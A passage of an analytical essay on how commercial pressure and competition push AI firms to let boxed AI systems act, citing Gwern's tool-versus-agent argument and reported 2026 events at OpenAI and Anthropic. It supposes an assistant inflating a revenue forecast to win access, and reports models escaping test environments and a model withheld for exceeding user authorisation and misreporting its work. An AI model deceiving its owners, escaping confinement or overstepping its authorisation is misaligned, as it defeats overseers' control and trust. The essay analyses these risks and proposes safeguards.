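Each firm does better by connecting, whatever the other does, so both connect and end up with 70 instead of 100. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The assistant is as dangerous as before, but the yearly risk that a firm will accept has risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

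Both firms would gain from an agreement to keep their AIs boxed, if each could check that the other was complying. A law that made them pay for more of the harm could also deter them from connecting their AIs. If a disaster cost the firm $1.2 billion, its expected loss would be $96 million and connecting would no longer be profitable. But a firm can't lose more than it owns. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other people bear any loss beyond what the firm and its insurers can cover, much as they do when a gatekeeper accepts a private bribe.

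Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised the related problem of first-mover advantage in *Thinking inside the box*. If the first group to build a very powerful AI gains a lasting lead, each group has a reason to rush its precautions. A group in such a race might expect to lose nearly everything by waiting, whereas the accounting firm risks only some of its customers.

### Why tools tend to become agents

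Some people have hoped that AI could be useful without acting. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky described a "tool AI" that works like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An oracle is similar, since people carry out what it recommends.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tool AIs will lose out to agents, which take actions themselves. His first argument is economic. He writes that customers want to be at their destination, rather than to have directions to it. Having a person approve every action also slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves.

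Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a report and a gatekeeper takes another hour to check it. Removing her would make the process twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the report takes 6 minutes to prepare and still an hour to check, so removing her would make the process eleven times as fast. The owners now give up much more output by keeping her, even though her salary and skill haven't changed.

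Gwern adds that a human check can become worthless. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. This is good evidence that people stop improving a strong system's answers, but weaker evidence against using a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper's job is to notice deception and no chess program was trying to deceive its partner.

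His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to examine, or run an experiment, should learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it. He offers a short proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool. It can decline to act and only answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent learns when to hold back. It also compares only the two systems' performance, whereas an owner has to consider what the agent might do wrong.

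Critics reply that most software has stayed passive. Spreadsheets do nothing until somebody types in them, and nobody seems to want one that acts unprompted. Modern AI models also get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of data, so an agent may be a small addition to what is mainly a tool. The second point weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but not his economic argument, because the owner can cheaply turn a capable tool into an agent if that takes only a small addition.

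Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He claims only that "the pressure will always be there". Refuting this would require showing that restraint lasts while rivals make money without it, not just finding a few cases of restraint.

### Exploiting the incentive and benefiting from it

An AI might deliberately exploit its owner's commercial interests. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent a year, slightly higher than in the earlier example, so that connecting the assistant costs its firm an expected $100 million and brings in $90 million. The firm should refuse. But it asks the assistant to forecast the new revenue, and the assistant, to gain access, puts it at $70 million instead of $50 million. This modest exaggeration raises the apparent benefit to $110 million, which is enough to reverse such a close decision, and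 the firm connects the assistant.

If the true figure had been $70 million, the firm would have made the same decision without any exaggeration, and might not have asked the assistant at all. The AI would then only have benefited from its owners' incentives, and the release would have been the firm's doing.

*Tools want to become agents*, an online post, describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is one of those resources, possibly the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. A tool that honestly recommended this would be doing what its owner asked, even if it had no wish to be free.

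A company can protect itself from an AI that exploits the incentive by keeping the AI out of decisions about its own access. People, or a separate system, can prepare the forecasts and later compare them with what customers paid. These precautions don't help against an AI that only benefits from the incentive, because the forecast is already honest. That AI may be just as dangerous once it has access. Sobel's enemy, which tells the truth until a lie is worth enough, could answer questions well and wait for customers to ask that it be given access.

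### Evidence that money widens access

The most advanced systems on sale already do much more than answer questions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it presented it as its best model for complex professional projects, such as building financial models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI also claimed that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that such agents exist because they make business sense and users want them. The site exists to warn about advanced AI, but the companies' own advertising largely supports this explanation.

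Companies also give AI access to their own work, without any customer asking for it. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. As Nolan reports, it warns that misaligned behaviour by models used inside the company could undermine that work or put flaws into future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If he is right, the company expects that keeping its models out of its own research would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

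The money at stake has grown quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Customers who had spent $100 were now spending about $900. According to Mowshowitz, revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, although he thought that growth had slowed and that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others. These totals cover everything the company sells, so they don't show how much customers pay for tools and how much for better answers.

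Developers also commit to spending before they have the revenue. Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $800 billion to nearly $900 billion, though some of the agreements are conditional. A company that has booked capacity years ahead needs customers to use it, and an agent that runs through the night uses more than an oracle that waits for questions. Large commitments therefore make a long pause more expensive, even for a company that is currently profitable.

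Competition seems to have changed at least one safety policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition fits the table above, in which keeping the AI boxed is worth 100 if the rival does the same and only 60 if the rival doesn't. There is a serious case for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. But a gatekeeper who expects a colleague to open the box can reason the same way. And if every developer adopts this condition, none of them will have a reason to stop in a close race.

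Customer demand can also lead an owner to restore a system it has withdrawn, without the system having to argue for its return. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI made it available again to paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

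The episode shows that users' attachment to a model can reverse a company's decision within days, which matters to a laboratory that plans to switch off an AI at the first sign of trouble. The parallel is limited, because GPT-4o gained no new access and OpenAI had replaced it to promote a newer product, not because it had found the model dangerous. The model's later withdrawal suggests that such pressure can fade once customers have moved to something else.

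### Pauses and a withheld release

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies also held back potentially profitable work after AI agents being tested reached real computer systems. These incidents illustrate another way out of a box, faulty confinement, which requires neither persuasion nor payment. In Anthropic's case, an error had left a test environment connected to the internet.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI wrote in August that the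 new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These were real costs, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued. OpenAI slowed development of future systems while still earning money from current ones. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls its main security document. A developer that can rewrite its own rules can tighten them after an accident, as OpenAI said it was doing, or loosen them when a rival catches up.

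A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after barring the models from the internet. It restricted their access despite the inconvenience, which is the opposite of what the commercial mechanism predicts. However, the restriction applied to research environments, where it did not risk losing customers.

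OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents search for ways out, and says it repaired the weaknesses they found. Earlier in the year, a review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found several other vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

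OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra had a more direct commercial cost, because this was a finished product. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, so the decision is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns.

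It is less clear that safety and revenue conflicted. Business customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and reports its work badly, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. It could also keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. About seven weeks later, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem, but also with it feeling that it couldn't wait. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, and whether OpenAI had changed that standard.

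Anthropic's pauses are also mixed evidence of restraint. It delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month, but NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it did so to better protect the model and other intellectual property from theft. Any company would want that protection, whatever it thought about release. After its own test incidents, Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This pause is better evidence of restraint because it limited what the models could do and protected no trade secret.

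Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reports that safety measures may slow the company's progress. Neither warning includes an estimate of the loss. The IPO expert Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning about revenue is weak evidence of how much Anthropic gave up.

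The decision rule can explain these pauses without assuming that the companies put safety first. A recent accident raises the owner's estimate of the danger, and so does public scrutiny of the next one. For a while the expected loss exceeds the gain from going ahead, and the company stops. Once it has repaired the fault, the gain exceeds the expected loss again and the company resumes. On this reading, commercial pressure determines what the companies do over several years, though safety findings can stop them for weeks at a time. But the executives may also have acted from real concern, which would have led to the same pauses.

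### Promises made to shareholders

Anthropic raised a record sum when it went public on 19 November 2026, and its value reached about $2 trillion that day. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment" of its systems for as long as safety required, and said business pressure would not change this. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that apart from inviting in outside evaluators it would wait for the rest of the industry. Both could be true if Anthropic is willing to delay its own unsafe systems but not to hold back safe ones to slow the race. The difficult case would arise if Anthropic considered a system probably safe and a rival was about to release a better one.

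The company's legal structure gives the promise some support. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the directors. The founders control just over half the votes on other matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

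The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). This gives them a strong reason to keep revenue growing, but like the well-paid gatekeeper who would not risk her job for a modest bribe, they also have a great deal to lose from a visible disaster. Their wealth should discourage a release that looks reckless, but it does little to discourage a series of small grants of access that each seem safe and raise the share price a little.

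### Records of access decisions

Public announcements can't show how often companies put revenue ahead of safety objections, because companies announce pauses and product launches but rarely disclose when they overruled a safety team. A developer could publish a record of every decision to widen an AI's access. Each entry would give the safety findings and revenue forecast from before the decision, say who made it and whether a rival already offered the same thing, and report any later reversal. Where secrecy was necessary, outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm that the record was complete.

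The useful entries would be those in which safety and revenue favored opposite decisions. Suppose a company had 60 such cases in two years, half of them within a month of a rival's launch. If it widened access in 24 of the 30 cases after a launch and in 9 of the other 30, competition would be a likely cause. If it refused to widen access in nearly all 60, the restraint of 2026 would look like regular practice. The revenue forecasts would need checking too. If those prepared with the AI's help were regularly too high and the others were not, the AI might be exploiting its owners' incentives.

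Companies could also run an experiment on low-risk requests, such as access to a harmless internal database. They would randomly show reviewers the revenue forecast either before or after the vote. If approvals rose sharply when reviewers saw the forecast first, the company should keep it from those who judge whether access is safe.
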